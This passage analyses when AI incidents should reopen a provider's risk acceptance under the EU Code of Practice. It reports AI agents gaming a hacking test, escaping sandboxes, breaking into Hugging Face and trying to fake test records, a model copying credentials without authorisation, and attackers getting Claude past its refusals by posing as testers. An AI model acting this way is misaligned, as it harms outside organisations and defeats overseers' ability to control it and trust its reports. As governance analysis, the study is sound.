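**Overlooked routes to harm.** Under Measure 2.2, a provider develops scenarios for each risk and builds its risk models on them, so a missing scenario also distorts the final estimate. Bloomfield and Rushby would want evidence that the list of scenarios is complete before anyone draws a firm conclusion from it. Nobody can give that evidence for a general-purpose model, because its possible uses are too varied. A more workable rule is that an omission defeats the determination if it reveals a new route to systemic harm that the existing safeguards would probably not block. No determination would last long if every unforeseen detail could defeat it.

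An incident can show that a provider's risk estimate was wrong, but this is harder when the estimate is verbal. Measure 3.4 lets providers express a risk as a percentage range or in words, such as "unlikely". An incident can contradict an estimate of 1% to 2% a year, at least if similar incidents keep happening, but it can hardly contradict "unlikely", because unlikely things sometimes happen. The AI Office should therefore give a verbal estimate less weight when a provider claims that an incident was consistent with it.

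### What the safety margin can absorb

The hypothetical provider's model took control of 9 simulated networks, against a limit of 20. The provider had set a safety margin of 8 networks, including 5 to allow for abilities the testers might have missed.

Suppose investigators copy the criminals' methods after an incident, and the model now takes over 11 networks. The provider had allowed for this kind of error. Even if it adds the full margin of 8 again to the new result, the total is 19, so its decision can stand.

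If the model takes over 13 networks, the answer is less clear. The 4 extra networks are within the allowance of 5 for missed abilities, so the provider could say that the margin worked as intended. But that leaves only 1 of the 5, and adding the full margin again brings the total to 21, over the limit. The provider should add the full margin unless it can explain why attackers who found 4 extra networks are unlikely to find several more.

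A margin can absorb only the kind of error the provider set it to cover. An allowance of 8 networks does not offset a monitoring failure, which needs a separate allowance. The margin also cannot absorb undercutting evidence. If the number of simulated networks no longer measures the danger, adding 8 to that number does not correct the problem.

### When an incident defeats nothing

A provider may have predicted incidents of the kind that happened and accepted the risk anyway. Suppose the provider wrote in its Model Report that its monitoring would miss about two serious cases of misuse a year. One such case within a year would be no reason to doubt the estimate, but five would be much harder to explain. If cases happen independently at an average rate of two a year, only about 5% of years will have five or more.

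A provider can defend its earlier decision by showing that it predicted the incident, but only if it wrote the prediction down beforehand and the harm was no worse than predicted. The incident must also have the cause the provider predicted. If the provider expected to miss attacks through stolen customer accounts, it cannot claim to have predicted an attack that got through a filter it had described as reliable. Finally, the risk must have been acceptable at the predicted rate. The AI Office would be very unlikely to accept a Model Report that predicted one biological attack a year, even if the prediction was accurate.

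An incident may also be unrelated to any systemic risk the provider assessed, as when the booking assistant lost an urgent referral. But before dismissing an incident on this ground, the provider should check that its list of risks was complete.

### Deaths linked to chatbot conversations

Families have sued AI companies over suicides that followed long conversations with a chatbot. A provider may have to report such a death as a serious incident, but it is harder to decide whether the death also undermines the provider's earlier determination that the systemic risks were acceptable.

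None of the four compulsory risks clearly covers such a case. Harmful manipulation comes closest, but the Code describes it as strategically distorting behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. A chatbot that agrees with a desperate user because it has learned to please people is probably not doing this. A provider that assessed only the compulsory risks could therefore say, perhaps correctly, that the death contradicts nothing in its Model Report.

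The Code lists risks to "public mental health" among the examples providers must draw on when looking for further risks. If a provider left this risk out without a good reason, the deaths may reveal a gap in its list of risks. Its conclusion that the overall systemic risk is acceptable would then rest on an incomplete assessment, even if every result in it is correct.

The provider's best reply is that the risk is not systemic, because it is not specific to the most advanced models. A much weaker chatbot can also encourage someone's despair. But the Code lists the ability to persuade and the number of users as possible sources of systemic risk. Users may trust a more capable model more, and a harmful tendency in a very popular model affects many people.

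A single user's suicide does not by itself defeat the earlier decision, because with enough users, some will die by suicide even if the chatbot played no part. Investigators can learn much more from the conversations than from the death alone. If the same harmful pattern appears with many users, the provider should go back to risk identification and decide whether public mental health belongs on its list of systemic risks. If it had already assessed that risk, the usual questions about rates, safeguards and margins apply.

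### One breach in numbers

A provider that claims its model could never help with a serious attack is proved wrong if the model helps with one. Most providers would make a weaker claim, such as that the yearly chance of a serious breach is 1%. One breach should make the provider less sure that its argument for that claim was sound, though it does not refute the claim.

Barrett and colleagues distinguish the risk an argument implies from the confidence the argument deserves. They compare this with a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and is right 95% of the time, where the 95% describes the reliability of the forecasts rather than tomorrow's weather.

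Suppose a provider's argument implies a 1% chance of a serious breach each year, and the provider is 95% confident that the argument is sound. If the argument is flawed, the yearly chance is 20%. The provider has set itself a limit of 5%. These figures are invented.

Among 2,000 providers in this position, the argument would be sound for 1,900, and 1% of those, or 19, would have a breach within a year. The argument would be flawed for the other 100, and 20% of those, or 20, would have a breach. The expected yearly risk is therefore 39 in 2,000, or about 2%. More than half of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, which a provider leaves out if it reports only the 1%.

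Now one of these providers has a breach. It is one of the 39, of which 19 have a sound argument, so its confidence should fall to 19/39, or about 49%. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

P(sound | breach) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.20) ≈ 0.49

The expected risk for the following year is now 0.49 × 1% + 0.51 × 20%, or about 11%. This is more than twice the limit, although the provider has learned nothing yet about how the breach happened.

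The provider then develops a patch that would cut the risk to 5% if the argument is flawed. The expected risk falls to 0.49 × 1% + 0.51 × 5%, or about 3%, which is below the limit. But the provider has to show that the patch achieves this reduction. If the patch has only an even chance of working and otherwise does nothing, the expected risk is about 7%. With these figures, the provider must be about 75% sure that the patch works to bring the expected risk down to the limit.

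| Situation | Confidence in the original argument | Expected yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before any incident | 95% | 2% |
| After a year without a breach | 96% | 2% |
| After one breach | 49% | 11% |
| After one breach, with a patch that has an even chance of working | 49% | 7% |
| After one breach, with a proven patch | 49% | 3% |
| After an incident that was equally likely either way | 95% | 2% |

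A year without a breach raises the provider's confidence by only about one percentage point, because most providers with a flawed argument also avoid a breach for a year. A short clean record is therefore poor evidence that the risk is acceptable.

In the last row, the incident was equally likely whether or not the argument was sound. Suppose a customer's employee leaks confidential documents that the model helped to write, and the yearly chance of such a leak is 10% in either case. Of the 2,000 providers, 190 with a sound argument and 10 with a flawed one would have a leak. The share of sound arguments among these 200 is still 95%, so the leak gives the provider no reason to change its mind about the argument, however much harm it does.

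Bloomfield and Rushby recommend judging evidence this way, by how well it distinguishes a claim from its opposite. One measure they describe takes the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, subtracts its probability if the claim is false, and divides the result by the sum of the two. This gives zero for the leak and (0.01 − 0.20) / (0.01 + 0.20), or about −0.9, for the breach. Since the lowest possible value is −1, the breach is strong evidence against the argument.

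Finding the cause of the breach can change the result again. Suppose the attackers stole a vetted customer's password, a risk the provider had included in its 1%. If such thefts would account for 90% of breaches when the provider's argument is sound but only 10% when it is flawed, the provider's confidence in the argument rises again to about 90%, and the expected risk falls to about 3% without any patch. The investigation could instead show that the attackers used a route the provider had ruled out, which would undermine most of the argument.

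### How far to trust such numbers

The result depends heavily on the provider's initial confidence. If the provider had been 99% confident instead of 95%, the expected risk after one breach would have been about 4%, which is below the limit. The decision to restrict the model could therefore depend on a difference of four percentage points in a figure that nobody can measure.

Confidence of 99% is also very hard to justify. Barrett and colleagues examined a small part of a safety case for cyber misuse. That part had seven components that all had to hold, so 95% confidence in the overall claim required 99.3% confidence in each.

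This may overstate the difficulty. The result comes from two formulas by Bloomfield and Rushby, and their 2025 paper *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* no longer recommends them for general use. The formulas treat every argument as a chain weaker than any of its links, but an argument that relies on two independent safeguards against the same attack may be stronger than one that relies on either safeguard alone.

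Barrett and colleagues also tried to estimate the probability that particular objections to a cyber safety case were correct. They prompted 50 copies of the AI model GPT-4o-mini to play experts such as economists and policy analysts. The resulting estimates were 68% that aggregated test scores miss real capabilities and 69% that serious attacks stay undisclosed. The results varied little between runs, but copies of one model are likely to share its errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are right. The objections are more useful than the estimates, since a provider can check its own argument against them.

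Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report gives examples of how both numbers and words can mislead. Before the Challenger shuttle disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates even though engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, decision-makers interpreted "fair chance" differently. For an AI provider, the risk calculation is most useful for showing which assumption decides the outcome, but it cannot prove that the risk is acceptable.

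The provider should at least set its probability estimates before an incident, including how likely a breach would be if its safety argument were sound. Afterwards, it will be tempted to set that probability high, which would make the breach seem like weak evidence against the argument. Barrett and colleagues warn that developers who build a safety case for their own system tend to reason towards the conclusion they want. They propose having people inside and outside the company look for flaws in the case, as a prosecutor would challenge a defence lawyer.

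Independent evaluators normally take part in a full reassessment, but the Code doesn't require the provider to consult anyone outside the company when it decides whether an incident calls for one. A larger company can meet its duties under Measure 8.1 by having a senior manager who monitors systemic risk and is not responsible for research or products. That manager would be a better choice to decide whether to reassess than the team that released the model.

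### Naming the triggers in advance

METR's example framework shows how a provider might state in advance what would reopen a decision. METR wrote it for a hypothetical developer and does not present it as a recommendation.

The example is most specific about changes the developer makes itself. The developer promises to run light tests each time effective computation doubles, after each phase of further training, and before it gives the model new tools or lets new teams use it. An outsider with access to the developer's records could check whether it had done so.

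The developer promises a full reassessment if there are material changes to the model's capabilities, tendencies, configurations or affordances, or to the "risk acceptance determination or its underlying assumptions". But an incident often shows that an assumption was wrong from the start, so only the developer's knowledge has changed. The developer could then argue that the clause does not apply until it decides to revise the assumption. The Code is stricter because it requires a reassessment once there are reasonable grounds to doubt the justification for accepting the risk.

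Precise risk tiers also help, though less than one might expect. In METR's example, a model reaches the cyber tier if it can solve, with 50% reliability, offensive tasks that would take a typical human expert eight hours. One successful attack of that difficulty doesn't show that the model has reached the tier, because the attackers may have failed many times before. If logs show that they tried 40 comparable tasks and succeeded at 24, the 60% success rate casts serious doubt on the claim that the model is below the tier. The developer can calculate this rate only if it keeps records of failed attempts.

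The hypothetical provider could write more useful triggers with the figures it already has. It might promise a full reassessment if anyone gets the model to take over more than 14 simulated networks, because it allowed for only 5 beyond the original 9. It might promise another if its monitoring misses 5 serious cases of misuse within 12 months, since it predicted 2. It would still need a general clause for other incidents, because it can't write a specific trigger for a route to harm it has overlooked.

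## The espionage campaign that used Claude, 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, a tool that lets its model Claude write and run software. Anthropic attributed the activity with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group was using Claude to break into companies and government agencies.

In this case, outsiders deliberately misused a model already on the market, unlike in the wiki and RubyGems incidents or the breaches during Anthropic's own evaluations in 2026. Help with large-scale cyberattacks is one of the four risks the Code requires providers to consider, so any decision to accept Claude's systemic risks under the Code would have had to cover that risk.

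### What Anthropic reported

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), released on 13 November. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins. The attackers persuaded Claude to help by posing as security testers and splitting the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own.

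Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack. In a shorter online account, Anthropic said people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data. For example, it reported login details that did not work and presented public information as a secret discovery. The attackers had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

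Over ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with authorities. It did not name the authorities, so it is unclear whether the AI Office was among them. If the Code's deadlines already applied and the break-ins were a serious cybersecurity breach, the first report was due five days after Anthropic learned of Claude's involvement, probably before it had finished investigating.

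### How strong the evidence is

Outside experts soon questioned how autonomous the attack had been, as Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) and Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* report. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, as saying that Anthropic was "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to have open-source models regulated out of existence. Another critic complained that Anthropic's report focused on how intruders can use Claude and neglected the needs of defenders.

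The complaint about defenders has some merit. Anthropic published no network addresses, file signatures or log excerpts, so other organisations cannot search their own systems for traces of the group, and researchers cannot check the figure of 80 to 90%. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected the peak speed in its online account from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second".

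Anthropic based its estimate of Claude's share of the work on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests. These are good evidence that software was sending most of the requests, but weaker evidence of how much the attack depended on Claude, since one human decision about which network to enter may matter more than a thousand automated scans. Anthropic also did not estimate how many targets the same group would have broken into with its usual tools.

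This dispute affects the acceptance determination mainly through what the campaign shows about Claude's abilities. If the critics are right, the campaign is weaker evidence that Claude can carry out attacks largely by itself. It is still evidence about the safeguards, because the attackers got Claude to take part in real break-ins, whether it did 30% of the work or 90%.

### What Anthropic had decided about cyber risk

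Anthropic's published policy at the time was its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force since 14 May. It required stronger safeguards once a model reached a "capability threshold", a level of ability that Anthropic specified in advance. The policy had such thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for the automation of AI research, but not for cyberattacks.

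Anthropic put cyber operations on a list of abilities that needed further investigation. It defined them as the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks, and gave orchestrating extensive, hard-to-detect network intrusions as one example. Anthropic was unsure what the right threshold was and thought stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same abilities. It promised to test its models before or after release and to document notable results.

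Measure 4.1 of the Code requires risk tiers for cyber offence, and a promise of ongoing assessment does not meet that requirement. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that setting and evaluating cyber thresholds can be challenging. But the Code makes no exception for compulsory risks such as this one.

Anthropic may have complied with the Code despite the gap in its policy, because the policy may not have been its Framework. When it announced its support for the Code, Anthropic described the required Frameworks as building on the Responsible Scaling Policy, which suggests a separate or expanded document. Outsiders have had to rely on the public policy. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), for example, compares version 2.2 of the policy with Measure 4.1. An unpublished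 Framework could have contained a cyber tier that such a comparison would miss.

Whether the duties already applied also depends on when the model was released, and Anthropic did not say which version of Claude the attackers used. In a July 2025 statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter named Claude 4 Opus among the most advanced models on the EU market. That model was still within the transition period for older models when the attack took place, but the duties already applied to any model released after 2 August 2025.

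Without knowing which version of Claude was used, it is also hard to identify the published assessment that the campaign might have contradicted. The relevant cyber results would normally be in the system card that Anthropic releases with each new model, which describes the model's abilities, safety tests and risks. The stronger protections that Anthropic announced in May 2025 do not help identify the assessment, because Anthropic linked them to its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

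### A foreseen attack or a failed safeguard

Anthropic's published policy had no cyber threshold for the campaign to cross. The campaign may still have shown that Anthropic's assumptions were wrong, either about its safeguards or about how fast attackers would learn to use Claude.

Anthropic can argue that it had foreseen this kind of attack. Its policy had described extensive network intrusions four months earlier, and in the summer Anthropic had reported a case in which people directed Claude's part in the intrusions much more closely than in this attack. The policy's basic safeguards include training models to avoid harm and automatically detecting misuse. The training failed here, but Anthropic detected the attack. A provider that uses several safeguards expects some to fail sometimes, and Anthropic confirmed break-ins at only a few of the targets.

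However, Anthropic detected the campaign too late to protect the organisations that the group had already entered. It attributes the detection to how sustained the attack was, so a shorter one might have escaped notice. The attackers stole private data, and there is evidence that they handed their access to other teams, which banning their accounts could not undo. Their cover story was also predictable, since genuine security testers ask for much the same help. Anthropic wrote that it had expected attackers' use of AI to advance but that the speed of the change stood out, so it may have underestimated how quickly this would happen.

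The public record better supports the view that the safeguards were weaker than Anthropic had assumed. The policy described this type of attack but did not estimate how often it would succeed or how much harm it would do. The November report does not give the campaign's start date, so outsiders cannot work out how long Anthropic took to detect it. Anthropic was also still prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early, which suggests that it found its existing detection too slow.

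Anthropic may have made suitable estimates in documents it did not publish. If its decision to accept the risk allowed for a few successful break-ins before detection, the campaign did not necessarily invalidate that decision, but if the decision relied on Claude refusing to take part, the campaign directly disproved that assumption.

It is harder to say whether Claude's abilities exceeded the earlier assessment. The policy's definition refers to destructive attacks, and stealing information is not usually considered destructive. The Code's description of cyber offence has no such limit and includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". Anthropic concluded from the campaign that the barriers to sophisticated attacks had dropped substantially and that less experienced groups might now be able to carry out similar attacks.

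The campaign is weak evidence for that conclusion. GTG-1002 was well resourced and professionally organised, so its success does not show what a beginner could do, although it relied mostly on freely available tools. But a provider that publicly draws this conclusion would struggle to convince the AI Office that it had no reasonable grounds to doubt its justification for accepting the risk. It would have to show that its earlier assessment had already assumed lower barriers.

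### What Anthropic decided afterwards

Besides the bans and notifications, Anthropic improved its classifiers, programs that flag suspicious use, and began developing new ways to investigate large, distributed attacks. It also said it had incorporated the attack pattern into its safety controls and its policies on cyber harm, but gave no details. Neither the report nor the online account contains a new acceptance determination for the model involved.

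The closest thing to a justification under Measure 7.2 is Anthropic's answer to why it continues to develop and release models that people can misuse in this way. Anthropic argues that the same abilities make Claude crucial for cyber defence, and mentions that its own investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the campaign. This is a reason to release capable models in general, but a justification under the measure would have to show that a particular model's risks meet the provider's criteria, with a safety margin.

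The defensive benefits could form part of such a justification, because the Code lists the balance between offence and defence among the possible sources of systemic risk. Anthropic would need evidence that the help Claude gives defenders reduces the risk enough. An example from its own security team is a start, but the organisations the group attacked may not have had the same help.

Anthropic changed its published rules on cyber risk soon afterwards. Shortly before 1 January 2026, it released its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyber offence and sets out tiers for evaluating models' capabilities. Anthropic presented the framework as its way of complying with California's new law on frontier AI and "other regulatory requirements", and did not mention the espionage campaign. The tiers may bring Anthropic closer to what Measure 4.1 requires, but setting new criteria does not mean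 that Anthropic has applied them to a model already on sale.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force since 24 February 2026, added Risk Reports, with rules on publication, redaction and external review. A Risk Report or a later system card could contain a new decision on cyber risk. It would revisit the decision that the campaign put in doubt only if it covered the version of Claude that the attackers used and explained how the campaign affected the reasons for accepting that version's risks. A card that covered only a newer model might show that Anthropic had learned from the campaign, but it would not revisit the earlier decision.

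### An unpublished reassessment, or none

Anthropic's account of the campaign is consistent with very different internal decisions. The table assumes that the Code's duties already applied to the model.

| What Anthropic may have done | What the AI Office would receive | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out a full reassessment and updated the Model Report | The updated report, within five business days of its approval | A summary, if and as far as Measure 10.2 requires one |
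| Concluded that its justification still held | Its record of that decision, on request | Nothing, unless Anthropic chose to publish it |
| Added safeguards without considering its justification | No decision, because none existed | The safeguards that Anthropic chose to announce |

Only the last of these would clearly fall short of the Code. The public record does not show which happened. The report was meant for security professionals, so the fact that it mentions no decision is weak evidence that Anthropic made none.

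Anthropic seems to have had enough time for a full reassessment. About eight weeks passed between the discovery of the campaign and the November report, and a full reassessment with new tests might take roughly that long. If Anthropic had completed one, it could have said so in a sentence without revealing anything useful to attackers.

Where necessary, Measure 10.2 also requires the provider to publish summaries of updates to its Framework and Model Reports. The provider may leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. It need not publish a Model Report summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. The measure sets no deadline for publication.

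A Model Report summary must include a high-level description of the risk assessment results and the mitigations. Those results should include whether the provider found the risks acceptable. The measure does not expressly require the provider to publish its detailed justification or the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Outsiders could therefore learn that a provider had accepted a risk again without learning why.

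A summary is arguably necessary after a campaign like this one. Anthropic believes that what it saw probably reflects how attackers use other companies' leading models too. Those companies may have to reassess their own models, and knowing which of Anthropic's assumptions failed would help them decide. A short summary could say, for example, that Anthropic now relies less on Claude's refusals and more on early detection, without explaining how the attackers got past either.

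## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face while looking for a way to cheat in a hacking test. Nobody had told them to attack it, whereas in the espionage campaign of 2025, people chose the targets and tricked Claude into helping.

The agents ran on two models. One, GPT-5.6 Sol, had gone on public sale on 9 July, two days before the break-in. The other was a research model that OpenAI says it never intended to release. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the test, so it can argue that the incident shows little about the version of Sol that customers use. If that argument is wrong, OpenAI had to justify Sol's risks again.

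### The break-in

The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known security flaw. The agent must write a working attack and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, to prove it succeeded. OpenAI runs the test without the classifiers that block dangerous requests from customers, to measure the most a model can do. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to separate them from the internet and each other.

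However, the agents could fetch software packages through a shared internal service. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI traced the problem to May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another in this service and used a flaw in it to reach the internet.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
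| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, which they allow to continue |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken administrator control of the package service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume with a rebuilt service |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases Sol |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it informs Hugging Face |
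| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely accepts this. A team noticed the message board in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not realise how important the board was.

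The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected passwords and keys for other internal systems. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It attributes about 95% of the attacking agents to the research model and 5% to Sol, which would be roughly 35 Sol agents. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

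Sol's part was smaller. One Sol agent repeated a method another agent had already used, ran code on a Hugging Face server and obtained temporary credentials. It tried to get wider access but failed. A second Sol agent copied some private data into a public dataset, and a third used a stolen credential from the message board to read ten protected rows of data.

### What the agents were trying to do

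Some ExploitGym tasks may have no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents assigned these tasks rarely gave up, and they were more likely to find and use the board when OpenAI let them spend more computation on reasoning.

Wijk and colleagues read the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate flags without solving the tasks. But they assumed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they looked for ways to fool it. The attack on Hugging Face was mainly a search for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

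OpenAI (2026) had given a simpler explanation on 21 July, that the models were trying to get the test solutions. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical account of the break-in, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He described it as somewhat cautious while it worked out what it could do.

The agents' lack of malice is only mildly reassuring. Many joined the attack after noting in their reasoning that it was outside their task, and some after calling it unethical. A few refused, and some tried to stop others from moving private data. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. When an agent knowingly breaks into a company to pass a test, that is evidence about the risk of losing control of a model, which the Code requires providers to assess.

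The two investigations report different findings on whether the agents managed to falsify their records, which affects how far OpenAI can trust its own tests. OpenAI states that, as far as it observed, none of the agents' attempts to manipulate their records altered the logs used by its graders or monitors. Wijk and colleagues found faked outputs in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. These were small, obvious experiments, and the steps the agents took to prepare them remained visible. The two statements may refer to different logs. Still, a provider whose models experiment with faking test records should check those records before relying on them for an acceptance determination.

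The outside investigation has limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and agreed the questions with the company, which set the dates and could remove confidential information from the report. They had too much material to read themselves, so they used Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse much of it. They warn that Sol may have described the agents' behaviour too charitably, and that they could not rule out that it deliberately deceived them.

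### What OpenAI had decided about Sol

Sol came out after 2 August 2025, so OpenAI needed an acceptance determination for it before release. Sol's Model Report is not public, so the best available evidence is OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, which applies its Preparedness Framework. The framework has two levels for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical.

OpenAI rated Sol High for cyber risk. At that level, a model can remove existing obstacles to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model can do more, such as planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI published three main grounds for releasing Sol:

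- **Limited ability.** In OpenAI's tests, Sol could find flaws and parts of attacks, but could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by itself. OpenAI also tested it on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, where it found bugs but produced no complete working attack.
- **Low rates of misbehaviour.** Sol was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, to go beyond what users intended, but the absolute rates remained low.
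- **Layered safeguards.** OpenAI trained Sol to behave safely and added classifiers that can stop an answer midway, scans of certain conversations and a search for suspicious patterns across conversations. It reserved the most sensitive cyber abilities for trusted defenders.

The warning about misbehaviour was quite specific. In one case from OpenAI's internal use, Sol found stored login credentials and, without the user's authorisation, copied them to another machine to keep a job running. *GPT-5.6*, thezvi's outside review of the card, concluded that Sol was too willing to override users' restrictions and also had a problem with lying.

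OpenAI sorts misbehaviour by severity. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling monitoring. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI had never seen Sol take one. OpenAI had also cautioned that benchmark thresholds cannot cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

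### Whether the test counts against the product

Under the Code, different safeguards do not make a different model. The Sol agents in the test and the Sol that customers use are therefore the same model under Measure 7.6, so the incident involved a model on the market. Whether or not OpenAI had to report the break-in, it was at least a possible ground for updating Sol's Model Report.

The research model counts only if it was similar to Sol. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale, but also called it "even more capable" and had trained it specifically for persistence and for working with other agents. Its capabilities and propensities are therefore probably materially different from Sol's. Even so, its behaviour could be a new development that casts doubt on the assessment of Sol, especially if both models learned their habits in similar training. OpenAI found that agents had learned to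 communicate through improvised channels during the training of "some OpenAI models", but named only the research model.

Sol's justification could arguably stand as it was. OpenAI rated Sol High, so it already assumed that the model could do serious damage without safeguards. It released Sol because it believed that the safeguards would prevent this. The test had removed them, so the attack could not show that they fail. The research model also did most of the work in the attack, and Sol mainly followed methods that other agents had found.

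OpenAI supports this argument with experiments it ran after the incident, including a test of how often a model attacks outside systems during ExploitGym. With the software and instructions from OpenAI's own products, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth of the rate with the simpler instructions it uses in research. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run that OpenAI checked. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the safeguards, but they thought the cyber classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

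The agents were also working under conditions that don't arise when an ordinary customer asks Sol to fix a spreadsheet. They had been told to hack, some of their tasks were probably impossible, and some agents could reason for far longer than OpenAI's products allow.

The case for reopening OpenAI's decision rests on how it tested Sol. Besides relying on safeguards, OpenAI kept Sol below Critical because Sol had failed to complete attacks on hardened targets in tests. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. If OpenAI's tests measured agents working separately, they may have underestimated what Sol can do in a group or with another model's notes. The results would then be weaker evidence that Sol is below Critical, although the incident does not prove that Sol has reached that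 level.

OpenAI's statements support this reading. On 21 July, it wrote that the incident implied that capabilities previously seen in tests "do apply in real-world settings". In August, it concluded that agents working together could successfully attack hardened production environments. These conclusions give OpenAI reason to reconsider a rating based partly on Sol's failure against hardened targets.

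The claim that Sol had never taken part in a broader misaligned plan is also harder to defend. Sol agents joined a coordinated attack and, according to Wijk and colleagues, knew it was unwanted. OpenAI's observation came from coding work rather than hacking tests, so it may still be accurate for coding, but it no longer supports a general belief that Sol does not behave this way.

Finally, not every customer has the protection that OpenAI tested. The hundredfold reduction depends on the instructions and software in OpenAI's own products, and a company that builds its own agent on Sol may use different ones. OpenAI recommends the reviewing model to customers, but they may choose not to use it. Trusted defenders can use cyber abilities that OpenAI blocks for others, so their version is closer to the one in the test.

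The original rate also matters, but OpenAI published only the size of the reduction. If, for example, 10% of test runs had led to an attack on outside systems, a hundredfold reduction would leave one run in 1,000. That rate may be tolerable in a rare and extreme test, but it would be alarming in a product that handles millions of tasks.

On balance, the incident gave OpenAI reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for Sol had been materially undermined, at least for cyberattacks and loss of control. The safeguards argument is a good reason to expect that the risk was still acceptable, but it relies on new experiments whose results were not part of the decision of 9 July. Those results belong in a full reassessment, where independent evaluators can check them.

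That reassessment could have been narrower than the first. OpenAI could probably have kept its biology results, because many of them come from written questions that give an agent little opportunity to tamper with the test. Sales could have continued during the reassessment, with tighter conditions for customers who run agents without the reviewing model, if OpenAI recorded why its existing safeguards were enough.

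### OpenAI's own use of Sol

The argument about safeguards does not apply to OpenAI's own use of the model, which Measure 4.2 also covers. The research model may fall under the Act's exemption for research before release, but Sol was on the market when the attack happened. OpenAI's staff ran it without the customer safeguards, so any justification for that use had to rely on the sandbox and monitoring.

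Both had already failed. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over the package service. It removed shared credentials, blocked the flaws it knew about and rebuilt the service. Less than two days after the new version came online, OpenAI was running cyber tests again and agents had found another way to the internet. This is the danger of adding a mitigation and carrying on. The fix closed particular routes, but the agents were still looking for new ones, and nobody had established why.

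The June takeover of the package service was arguably itself a near miss, because agents that can reach the internet with stolen administrator rights can attack others. If Sol's Model Report covered OpenAI's own use, the company should have considered before the 9 July release whether its assumptions about containment still held. It is unclear whether Sol agents took part in the takeover, but the same environment was supposed to contain them.

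After the break-in, OpenAI restricted its own use much more than customers' use. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and did not automatically allow lower-risk cyber tests to resume. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) announced that OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the chain of thought in all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

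Staff had received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue, so an alert alone would not have been enough. OpenAI therefore now requires staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which is sensible when nobody yet knows what an agent is doing.

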